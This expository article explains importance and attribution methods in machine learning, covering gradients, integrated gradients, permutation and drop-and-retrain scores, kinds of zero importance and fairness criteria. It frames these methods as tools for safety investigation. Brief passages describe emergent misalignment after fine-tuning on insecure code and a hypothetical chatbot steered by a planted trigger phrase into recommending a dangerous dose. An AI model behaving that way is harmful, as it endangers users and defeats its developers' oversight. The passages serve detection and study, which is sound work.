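# Importance functions in machine learning and their use in analysing model behaviour for safety

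## What an importance function is

In machine learning, an importance function is a rule that assigns each part of a system a number measuring how much that part mattered to something a model did. The parts may be words in a prompt, examples in the training data or components inside the model. Researchers use these rules to debug models, to justify individual decisions to the people they affect, and to find out why a model behaved badly. The results tend to look similar, as rankings or coloured heatmaps, but the rules that produce them differ considerably.

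### Models, training and gradients

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between simple units (neurons) arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed once training stops, but the activations still vary with the input.

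Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on known examples. Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts a flat's rent as w times its floor area. With w = 2 and an area of 3, it predicts 6. If the true rent is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input, activation or parameter changes slightly. The gradient of the loss with respect to w has one entry, 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w lowers the loss. A small step from 2 to 2.18 moves the prediction to 6.54 and cuts the loss to about 6.05. Training a large model repeats steps like this one, adjusting billions of parameters at once. Many importance functions rely on gradients with respect to inputs or activations. In this example, the gradient of the predicted rent with respect to floor area is w, so the prediction rises by w for each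 extra unit of area.

Developers first pretrain a large language model on billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions or read medical scans.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice. The name comes from work by Betley and co-workers in 2025. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned replies to unrelated messages as mild as "I am bored".

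### One score per part

An importance function needs three things: a model f, a behaviour measure φ and a list of parts p₁, …, pₙ. The behaviour measure is the quantity under investigation, such as the probability of a certain answer or the loss on a certain text. The function returns one importance score per part:

I(f, φ, {p₁, …, pₙ}) = (s₁, …, sₙ)

The simplest rule is to remove a part, measure φ again, and score the part by how much φ falls. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.90 to a prompt of three sentences. The probability is 0.88 without the first sentence, 0.30 without the second, and still 0.90 without the third, so the scores are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.

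This recipe also works when the parts aren't sentences. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a single attribution function g that can score three kinds of part for a given output. Features are pieces of the input, such as pixels, word pieces (tokens) or columns of a table. Training examples are the items the model learned from. Components are internal pieces of the network, from single neurons up to whole layers or subnetworks. Three research communities formed around these kinds of part and separately invented much the same techniques.

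| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover a patch of an image with grey and run the model again | Retrain the model without one example | Alter one activation and run the model again |
| Gradient | Take the rate at which the output changes with each input | Compare the gradient of the loss on the training example with the gradient on the test input | Multiply the change in an activation by the gradient at that activation |
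| Linear fit | Fit a weighted sum to outputs on partly masked inputs | Fit a weighted sum to outputs of models trained on different subsets | Fit a weighted sum to outputs with different sets of components disabled |

In the bottom row, the fitted weights serve as the scores.

That position paper also records the opposing view that the three fields have done well separately and would continue to do so. Although their methods share a form, they differ in practice, because deleting a word leaves the model unchanged while deleting a training example produces a different model. If the system keeps learning from data it helped to generate, deleting an example may also change all the later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore treats an attribution question as incomplete until the investigator has specified the unit to perturb, what happens to later data after the perturbation,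 and the final quantity to evaluate. Specifying one of these does not determine the others. According to the paper, many disputes in the data attribution literature arise because people use similar words for different counterfactuals, and have little to do with whose estimator is better.

Scores for input features are just as underspecified. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list five choices that can affect such a score: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, which path to follow from the reference to the real input, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass backwards through the network. They conclude that every method makes assumptions. These choices visibly affect the results. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and co-workers, in which the median rank correlation between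 explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### What papers call it

Few papers use the term "importance function" for this object. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses "attribution" and gives "relevance" and "contribution" as alternatives. Work on images often uses "saliency", and work on training data often uses "influence" or "data valuation". These names do not reliably distinguish the methods, so a method's formula is a better guide to what it measures. For example, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) found that papers on saliency maps had variously defined a pixel's "contribution" as sensitivity, relevance, local influence, a Shapley value (a concept from game theory) or the activation of a filter.

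*Logic Constraints to Feature Importances* (Picchiotti and Gori, 2021) has the closest match to the phrase "importance function". It defines "local feature importance" as a function that takes a model and one input and returns a list of numbers between 0 and 1. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) uses nearly the same definition for text, with one score per token, and notes that the scores can be as coarse as "important" or "not important".

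In statistics and simulation, "importance function" has older meanings unrelated to explaining a model. Importance sampling estimates an integral of some function f by drawing points from a convenient probability density g and averaging f/g over them. *Importance Sampling in Bayesian Networks* (2012) calls g the importance function, as is usual in that field. Engineers who simulate rare failures split promising simulation runs into copies so that more of them reach the failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) defines the importance function as one that gives each state of the system a level, which determines when to split.

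### Local or global, signed or unsigned

A global score is a property of the model alone, while a local score also depends on the input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) illustrates this with a medical model, where a global method gives age one score and a local method gives it a different score for each patient.

The two can rank features in opposite orders even in a very simple model. Ancona and colleagues use a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

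C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

One natural global score is the coefficient, which is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. The matching local score is the coefficient times the input, so someone who puts 1,000 into the first investment and 20 into the second has local scores of 1,050 and 200. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives both scores. An extra unit of money adds far more in the second investment, so someone deciding where to put new money needs the coefficients. But most of this person's forecast capital comes from the first investment, and explaining that forecast requires the local scores.

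The labels "local" and "global" can also mislead, because for this formula Ancona and colleagues use them in nearly the reverse of the common way. They call the bare coefficients a "local" attribution because they describe the effect of tiny changes around the input. They reserve "global" for effects measured against a baseline, a comparison input that stands for the feature being absent.

Scores may also carry a sign. Signed heatmaps usually show features that raise the output in red and features that lower it in blue. Other methods keep only the size. Picchiotti and Gori take absolute values and divide by the largest, so the two investments would score 0.105 and 1, and a coefficient of −10 would score the same as +10. In safety work, this can remove the most important information, since a phrase that pushes a model towards a harmful answer would look the same as one that restrains it.

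Dropping the sign does help when averaging local scores into a global one. Suppose the output rises at a rate of 3 with a feature on half the data and falls at a rate of 3 on the other half. The plain average is 0, as if the feature had no effect. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) squares the rates, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 3. It then rescales the scores so that they sum to 100 across all features.

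### A case small enough to check by hand

*A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) sets out five axioms that any sensible importance score should satisfy for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 (false) or 1 (true). It calls a rule that obeys them an "importance value function". The bound axiom keeps every score between 0 and 1. Under the dummy axiom, a variable scores 0 if the function does not depend on it. Under the dictator axiom, a variable x scores 1 if it determines the result by itself, so that the function is just x or "not x". Type invariance means that scores stay the same when variables are renamed or when the roles of true and false are swapped for one of them. The last axiom, modular encapsulation consistency, compares two functions f and h that use some variables only through a shared sub-formula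 g. It applies when changing g from false to true never changes either function from true to false. If controlling g makes f at least as easy as h both to force true and to force false, then each variable in g must score at least as high in f as in h.

One rule that meets all five is the influence of a variable, which is the probability that flipping the variable changes the result when all inputs are equally likely. This differs from the influence functions used for training examples. For example, the function "x or (y and z)" has eight possible inputs.

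| x | y | z | Result | Flipping x changes it | Flipping y changes it | Flipping z changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

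Flipping x changes the result in six of the eight rows, so x scores 3/4. Flipping y matters only when x is 0 and z is 1, which happens in two rows, so y scores 1/4, and by symmetry so does z. The three scores sum to 1.25, which is neither the function's maximum output (1) nor its average over the eight rows (5/8). Importance scores need not add up to the output, though some methods for input features are designed to guarantee a sum of that kind, a property known as completeness.

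The five axioms do not determine a single rule either. For "x or y", the influence of x is 1/2. A rival score, called blame, also counts cases where x would matter after a few other variables are flipped, but gives them less weight. One version of blame gives x 5/8. Both scores satisfy every axiom. Two valid rules can even put the same variable at opposite ends of the scale. For "exactly one of x and y is true", flipping x always changes the result, so the influence of x is 1. Another rule, which Harder and colleagues show to be valid, measures how much more predictable the result becomes when x alone is fixed at a random value. This rule gives x a score of 0, because the result is still equally likely to be true or false.

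The influence is the only rule that satisfies the dummy and dictator axioms and one further condition: a variable's score must equal the average of its scores in the two simpler functions obtained by fixing another variable at 0 and at 1. In "x or (y and z)", fixing z at 0 leaves just x, where x scores 1. Fixing z at 1 leaves "x or y", where x scores 1/2. The average is 3/4, as in the table.

The choice of behaviour measure matters even for a formula this small. For "x, or exactly one of y and z", a score for a variable's power to force the result true gives x 0.75 and the others 0.25 each. A score for the power to force it false gives all three 0.25, because guaranteeing a false result requires setting all three. Harder and colleagues suggest such one-sided scores for assigning responsibility when a system violates its specification, which is close to what a safety investigation does.

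### Three questions for an investigator

Suppose a fine-tuned chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a user who only asked how to sleep better. An investigator might take φ to be the probability of that recommendation and first ask which part of the prompt caused it. It could be an innocent detail or a hidden trigger phrase that someone planted during training. These parts of the prompt are features, and the investigator can test them by rerunning the model on edited prompts.

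Developers can also ask which internal component produced the behaviour. If one direction in the activations or a few neurons account for most of it, developers may be able to monitor or suppress them without retraining the whole model.

Importance functions can also score training examples. *Concept Influence*, a 2026 project from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses such scores to try to find the harmful examples behind emergent misalignment and prevent the behaviour. Training examples usually take the most compute to test directly, because the model has to be trained again without the example being tested.

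Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for a unified view, describe a model whose feature scores do not indicate that it relies on a sensitive attribute, but whose component scores identify a set of neurons that encode a biased pattern.

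## What a score of zero can mean

A sensitive attribute can score zero on one importance function and well above zero on another, even when both are calculated correctly. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) attributes this to the several different claims that people can make by calling a feature "important". It defines each claim by its null, the exact condition under which a feature counts as irrelevant. In the table, f is the model's function, Y is the true outcome the model is meant to predict, and x is the feature being scored.

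| Kind of zero | Condition |
|---|---|
| Global functional | Changing x never changes f, whatever the other features are |
| Local functional | Changing x does not change f anywhere in some small region around this input |
| Pointwise functional | The slope of f with respect to x is 0 at this input |
| Marginal statistical | x and Y are independent, so x on its own gives no information about Y |
| Conditional statistical | x and Y are independent given all the other features, so x adds nothing to what they reveal |
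| Risk-based | The lowest expected loss that any model of a chosen type can reach is the same without x |
| Causal | Setting x to a different value by intervention leaves the probabilities of Y unchanged |

The functional conditions depend only on the model, not on data. A global zero implies a local zero, and a local zero implies a pointwise zero, but the converses are false. The function x² has zero slope at x = 0 but changes with any step away from 0, so its zero there is pointwise but not local. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the feature has a local zero but not a global one.

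Flat spots like this occur in practice. Raskutti and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show the size of the slope at each pixel, for ten handwritten zeros. The maps were almost blank for the digits that the network classified correctly, because its confidence was so high that a small change to any pixel barely affected its output. The network's answers still depended on the pixels.

The risk-based zero depends on the type of model and on the loss. If the outcome is x₁² and the data include a second column x₂ = x₁², the second column adds no information to the first. A linear model still gets worse without it, because no straight line in x₁ matches the square. Conversely, a feature that affects only how widely the outcome scatters around its average is informative but does not help a model trained on squared error, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues show in *A Guide to Feature Importance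 Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024).

### Identical features and exclusive or

Suppose x₁ is a fair coin flip (0 or 1), x₂ is an exact copy of it, and the outcome Y equals x₁. A model that uses only x₁ is always right, and its output is perfectly correlated with x₂ even though it never uses x₂. Dropping either feature and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the other one. Both features therefore have a risk-based score of zero, including x₁, the only one the original model uses. Dropping both cuts accuracy to 50%, which can't be inferred from the individual scores.

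We can't tell from the data which of the two features a model uses. Raskutti and colleagues point out that ½x₁ + ½x₂, which depends on both, gives the same predictions as x₁ or x₂ alone on every real example.

Exclusive or produces the reverse pattern. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, with Y = 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whatever x₁ is, Y is 1 half the time, so x₁ alone does not help predict Y, and neither does x₂. Together they determine Y. An analyst who screened features one at a time by correlation would discard both. Two valid rules in Harder and colleagues' work could therefore give the same variable scores of 1 and 0 on this function.

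A feature can score zero and still have a causal effect on the outcome. Suppose a drug x lowers blood pressure m, and m alone determines the risk of a stroke. Anyone who already knows m learns nothing more about that risk from x, but giving the drug still changes the risk.

In the next table, "yes" means that the zero applies. The model for the chain reads only m.

| Feature | Model never uses it | Independent of Y | Independent of Y given the rest | Dropping it costs nothing | Intervening changes nothing |
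|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair: x₁, the original | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Identical pair: x₂, the copy | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exclusive or: either bit | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Chain: x, the drug | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The last entry for exclusive or follows from the causal condition, which compares probabilities over the whole population. Forcing x₁ to either value leaves each value of Y with probability one half, even though flipping x₁ always flips Y in any single case. Raskutti and colleagues list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which fits a case-by-case reading of causation better than it fits their own definition.

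### Shuffling a column or retraining without it

Two common scores for a feature's predictive value start from the same model:

permutation importance = loss with the feature's column shuffled − original loss

drop-and-retrain importance = loss of a new model trained without the feature − original loss

Shuffling moves each value of the feature to a random row, so the column keeps its distribution but loses its connection to everything else. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001. Drop-and-retrain importance is also called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

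If the loss is the share of wrong answers, shuffling x₁ in the identical pair raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, while shuffling x₂ leaves it at 0. Retraining the model without one of the two features also leaves the loss at 0, so both features score 0. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model relies on a sensitive attribute should use the shuffled score, because retraining produces a different model. Retraining is suited to deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting.

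Permutation importance has its own weakness, which is that it can give a positive score to a feature unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with another pair of identical features, x₁ and x₂, that are both unrelated to Y. The model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is always 0 on the original data, and 0 is the best possible guess. If all variables are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets a score of 2.

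Shuffling creates inputs that never occur. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling tests the model on pregnant men. A flexible model has no data for such inputs, so its output depends largely on how it happens to extrapolate. In their simulation, five of ten features had the same true coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2, whereas with linear regression it kept the right order.

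Retraining pushes the scores of correlated features down instead. Hooker and Mentch derive the permutation and drop-and-retrain scores for a linear model. If two features have variance 1, correlation 0.9 and coefficients of 1, each has a permutation importance of 2 per example, the same as with no correlation. Its drop-and-retrain importance is about 0.19, because the remaining feature explains 81% of the missing one's variance. Hooker and Mentch regard this reduction as expected behaviour, but it means that a feature may score low because another can replace it. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of features together and retrain.

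Conditional permutation is a compromise that replaces a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the other features, so it does not record a man as pregnant. Under squared error, its ideal value is exactly twice the drop-and-retrain score. It needs no second predictive model, but it does need a good estimate of how the features depend on one another.

### What a feature could do and what it did

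A slope measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but an investigator studying one answer usually wants to know how much the feature contributed to it. That contribution can be zero even where the sensitivity is highest, as it is for someone who has put no money into the second of the two investments.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. The two can also rank inputs in opposite orders. For the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at 0, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the x₁ term contributes 0 to the output and the x₂ term contributes 1.

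Methods built on plain gradients also have this limit. In a regression test, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that the gradient and a smoothed version of it gave every feature with a linear effect a score close to 1, however much that feature had changed the individual prediction. Ancona and colleagues do recommend such scores for finding how to alter an input to get a desired change in the output, as an attacker does when looking for a tiny edit that fools a classifier. But when a chatbot has given a dangerous answer, the model may be highly sensitive to a trigger phrase that was absent from the prompt and played no part in that answer.

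### Fairness criteria as different zeros

The choice of zero matters in practice when the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Demographic parity requires a model's decisions to be independent of the attribute, so every group has the same approval rate. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Raskutti and colleagues classify demographic parity as a marginal zero and counterfactual fairness as a causal zero.

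Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in the north of a city and no one else, and that 80% of one language group and 20% of another live there. The approval rates are then 80% and 20%, so demographic parity fails. Whether counterfactual fairness fails depends on why the groups live where they do. If the region their grandparents came from influenced both their language and their address, changing only a person's language would not change their address or the decision. If landlords turn away speakers of one language, changing a person's language could change their address and therefore the decision. The lender's records may look identical in both cases.

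A model can also satisfy parity while treating every individual unfairly. Suppose each applicant has a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of group, and the model's decision is the exclusive or of that bit and the group. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but switching any applicant's group reverses the decision. This model passes the causal test as Raskutti and colleagues write it, because their version compares approval probabilities across the population. The original criterion is stricter because it compares outcomes for the same person.

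Researchers disagree about how much the two criteria differ. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying the counterfactual criterion also satisfies parity, and that an algorithm satisfying parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any predictor with parity, one can construct a causal story that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Silva seems to be right about the general case, as the exclusive-or lender shows, but part of Rosenblatt and Witter's claim holds under extra assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a model of university admissions with no hidden common causes, and *Counterfactual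 Fairness* (2017), which proposed the criterion, gives other conditions under which the implication holds. The Berkeley model does not cover the lender whose applicants share a family history, because that history is a hidden common cause.

### Which methods detect which zero

Raskutti and colleagues tested a range of methods on ten artificial datasets, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. Because they had written the formulas that generated the data, they knew which features were irrelevant, and in which sense. They measured the share of each method's total score that went to irrelevant features.

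In one dataset, every useful feature had a highly correlated proxy that added nothing to the prediction. Correlation gave the proxies high scores, which is correct for the marginal claim but wrong for all the others. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic decoy, gave the proxies scores of zero, and did so more reliably with more data. Drop-and-retrain importance detected quadratic effects that correlation missed, but it failed on interactions such as exclusive or because the retrained models had too few examples to learn them well. When useful features came in nearly identical pairs, drop-and-retrain scored them so low that they were hard to tell from noise.

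Permutation importance gave high scores to both members of those pairs, and both appeared in the true formula. Raskutti and colleagues count one member of each pair as conditionally irrelevant. Strictly, that holds only for exact copies, and theirs differed by a little noise. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over many sets of other features, credited early links in a causal chain even though the last link contained all the information needed for prediction.

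MinShap, a variant of the Shapley value, uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. On data from 461 breast tumours, it gave all 300 molecular features a score of zero, yet a random forest could distinguish the two tumour types fairly well from the same features. The typical feature had a correlation of about 0.72 with the feature most similar to it, so almost every feature had a substitute.

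Raskutti and colleagues accept several meanings for a score of zero, but Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, want a single meaning for all global scores of predictive value. Their "minimal axiom" requires a score to be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. Methods may still differ in the size of their non-zero scores. Standard Shapley values fail the axiom because they give a non-zero score to a useless feature when it is correlated with a useful one.

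The most contested claim by Reyero Lobo and colleagues is that permutation importance gives a score of zero to any feature that adds nothing to the others. Ewald and colleagues had linked permutation importance to marginal independence and judged it unsuitable for assessing conditional independence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that an ideal predictor ignores such a feature, so shuffling it does not worsen the predictions. In exclusive or, each bit alone is uninformative about the output but still gets a positive permutation score, which supports their position. The x₁ − x₂ example does not refute it, because they assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

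A trained model, however, is not an ideal predictor. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that the permutation score of an irrelevant but correlated feature may not shrink to zero as the test set grows, which leads to false discoveries. Reyero Lobo and colleagues get their score of zero by letting the model improve with more training data. In their simulation with 5,000 examples and ten correlated features, permutation importance gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. They say they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, so a small positive score remains hard to interpret.

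Ewald and colleagues also tested the methods on bicycle rentals, where every method that meets the axiom gave the year a score of zero. Hooker and Mentch, using hourly records of bicycle rentals, had warned that an analyst who screens features by permutation might make the mistake of keeping temperature and discarding the year. The zero scores need not contradict this warning, because a conditional score of zero depends on which other columns are in the data. The version of the data that Ewald and colleagues describe includes the number of days since collection began in 2011, which determines the year.

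## Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is one of the earliest importance scores for an input feature. For an image classifier, let S be the network's output for one class, such as "gazelle". The score of pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which S changes with the pixel's brightness xᵢ. A single backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel, whereas measuring the effect of covering each pixel would take a separate run per pixel.

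Heatmaps of plain gradients look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the slopes fluctuate over very short distances. They altered an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the network's answer stayed the same, yet the slopes at a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the results:

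SmoothGrad score of pixel i = (1/n) × sum of ∂S/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of the image

Noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. On 200 randomly chosen images, Smilkov and colleagues found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody knew which pixels the network used, and a more coherent map may not be more accurate.

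To estimate a contribution, many methods multiply the slope by the feature's value, which is exact for a linear model such as the one with two investments. In other models, gradient times input amounts to drawing a straight line from the current input back to zero:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ sum of xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets zero importance. Sharp edges in the photograph can also appear in the heatmap even when the gradients contain no edges.

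### Saturation

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a common non-linear function in neural networks. The flat-topped ramp from the discussion of zeros can be written as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Smoothing does not solve this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the distance from 0 to 2, almost never moves the input to the sloping part. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies land there, so the score is 0.16, which depends mostly on the chosen noise.

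Image networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened a photograph from black to full brightness and recorded the network's output for the correct class. The output rose early and was barely changing by the end, so gradients taken at full brightness miss the earlier range where the output rose.

### Averaging the slope along a path

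Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method measures slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Let α be the fraction of the distance covered along the straight line between them, and let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at that point. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

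Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and one term for each feature on the right. That term is the feature's score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A feature's score is its change from the baseline x′ to the input x, multiplied by the average slope of f with respect to that feature along the straight line between them. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

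For the ramp with input 2 and baseline 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. With baseline 1.5, the whole line lies on the flat part, so the score is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Both scores are correct, because the output at 2 is 1 higher than at 0 and the same as at 1.5.

In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. With five steps, the points for the first calculation are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, so running the model on both is enough to check the total. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% of this difference using 20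 to 300 steps, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Because the check only covers the total, it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

The scores also helped with debugging. They showed that a model that sorted questions by the type of answer required gave sensible weight to "how many" for numerical answers, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

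### The axioms

Integrated gradients came with a list of properties that its inventors thought any attribution method should have. Sensitivity requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The ramp shows that plain gradients fail this test. The dummy axiom requires an unused feature to score 0. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

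Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Here are two such networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives both the scores 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT, an earlier method, would give an investigator different explanations of this identical behaviour. It passes credit back through each unit according to the unit's total change from the baseline. In the first network, the last unit's total input rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) while its output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to get 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from 0 to 2 and no later step halves the contributions, so the scores are 2 and −1.

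These properties do not determine the path. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives each feature a score of 1/2. If the path raises x₁ first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets the whole score of 1. Both paths satisfy completeness. The argument for the straight line is symmetry, the requirement that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

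### When is it the only method?

The 2017 paper concluded that integrated gradients was the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples. For example, a method can follow the straight line whenever two features have equal values and equal baselines, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, and follow a different path otherwise.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) repairs the claim that the method is unique by proving it under four different sets of conditions.

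| Methods considered | Conditions that only integrated gradients meets |
|---|---|
| Methods with one path, along which no feature reverses direction | Symmetry; changing a feature's units leaves the scores alone |
| All baseline methods | Linearity; completeness; the same rule about units; no negative scores if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input; proportional shares if the output depends only on the sum of the features |
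| All baseline methods | Linearity; completeness; dummy; a feature with a steeper slope everywhere gets at least as high a score per unit of change |
| All baseline methods, for very smooth functions | A fixed rule for products of features; scores that converge when polynomials approximate the function |

The rule about units fills the gap in the original argument. Under this rule, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its importance. Any features that differ from their baselines can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the path from baseline to input must have the same shape in every case. Symmetry then requires that path to be straight.

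The conditions are less obviously desirable than the original axioms. Proportional shares come from economics, where they are a natural way to divide the return on a joint investment, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that such shares make more sense there. The rule for products divides credit in proportion to exponents, so for x₁²x₂ at (2, 2) with baseline zero, x₁ gets two thirds of the output of 8. Someone who preferred equal shares of 4 would need another method, but no theorem shows that preference to be wrong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

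Taimeskhanov and Garreau, in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms themselves. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and dummy already fix every score. Adding linearity means that, for any smooth model, the scores equal

(slope at any chosen point) × (input − baseline) + a remainder

They prove an upper bound on the remainder, and this bound shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. Methods that obey the axioms would then behave much like gradient times input and might share its faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges. They conclude that the completeness and dummy axioms are too restrictive.

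The formula is right, but the limit is a weaker argument against integrated gradients than it seems. The limit is loose for sharply bent functions such as the ramp, where gradient times input gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 1. It also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores, which is not true of integrated gradients. The function 0.01 × sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) always stays within 0.01 of 0, but its slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 1 and −1, so the features score 1 and −1. This is arguably a worse problem for integrated gradients than being too similar to gradient times input.

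Their alternative keeps linearity and builds scores from indicator functions, which are 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Sums of such functions can approximate any continuous model, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau choose scores for a single box and add them up. One choice gives each feature the model's average output when that feature stays fixed and the others vary evenly over their range. Without the dummy axiom, however, a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score. If the model just outputs x₁, which lies between 0 and 1, this rule gives x₂ a score of 1/2.

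### The baseline is part of the question

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness with any baseline, so the axioms don't determine which one an investigator should use. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network by Mamalakis and co-workers that estimates the global mean temperature from a map. With a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the prediction was 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they are high across the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than that period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stand out. With a map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and all the scores are small.

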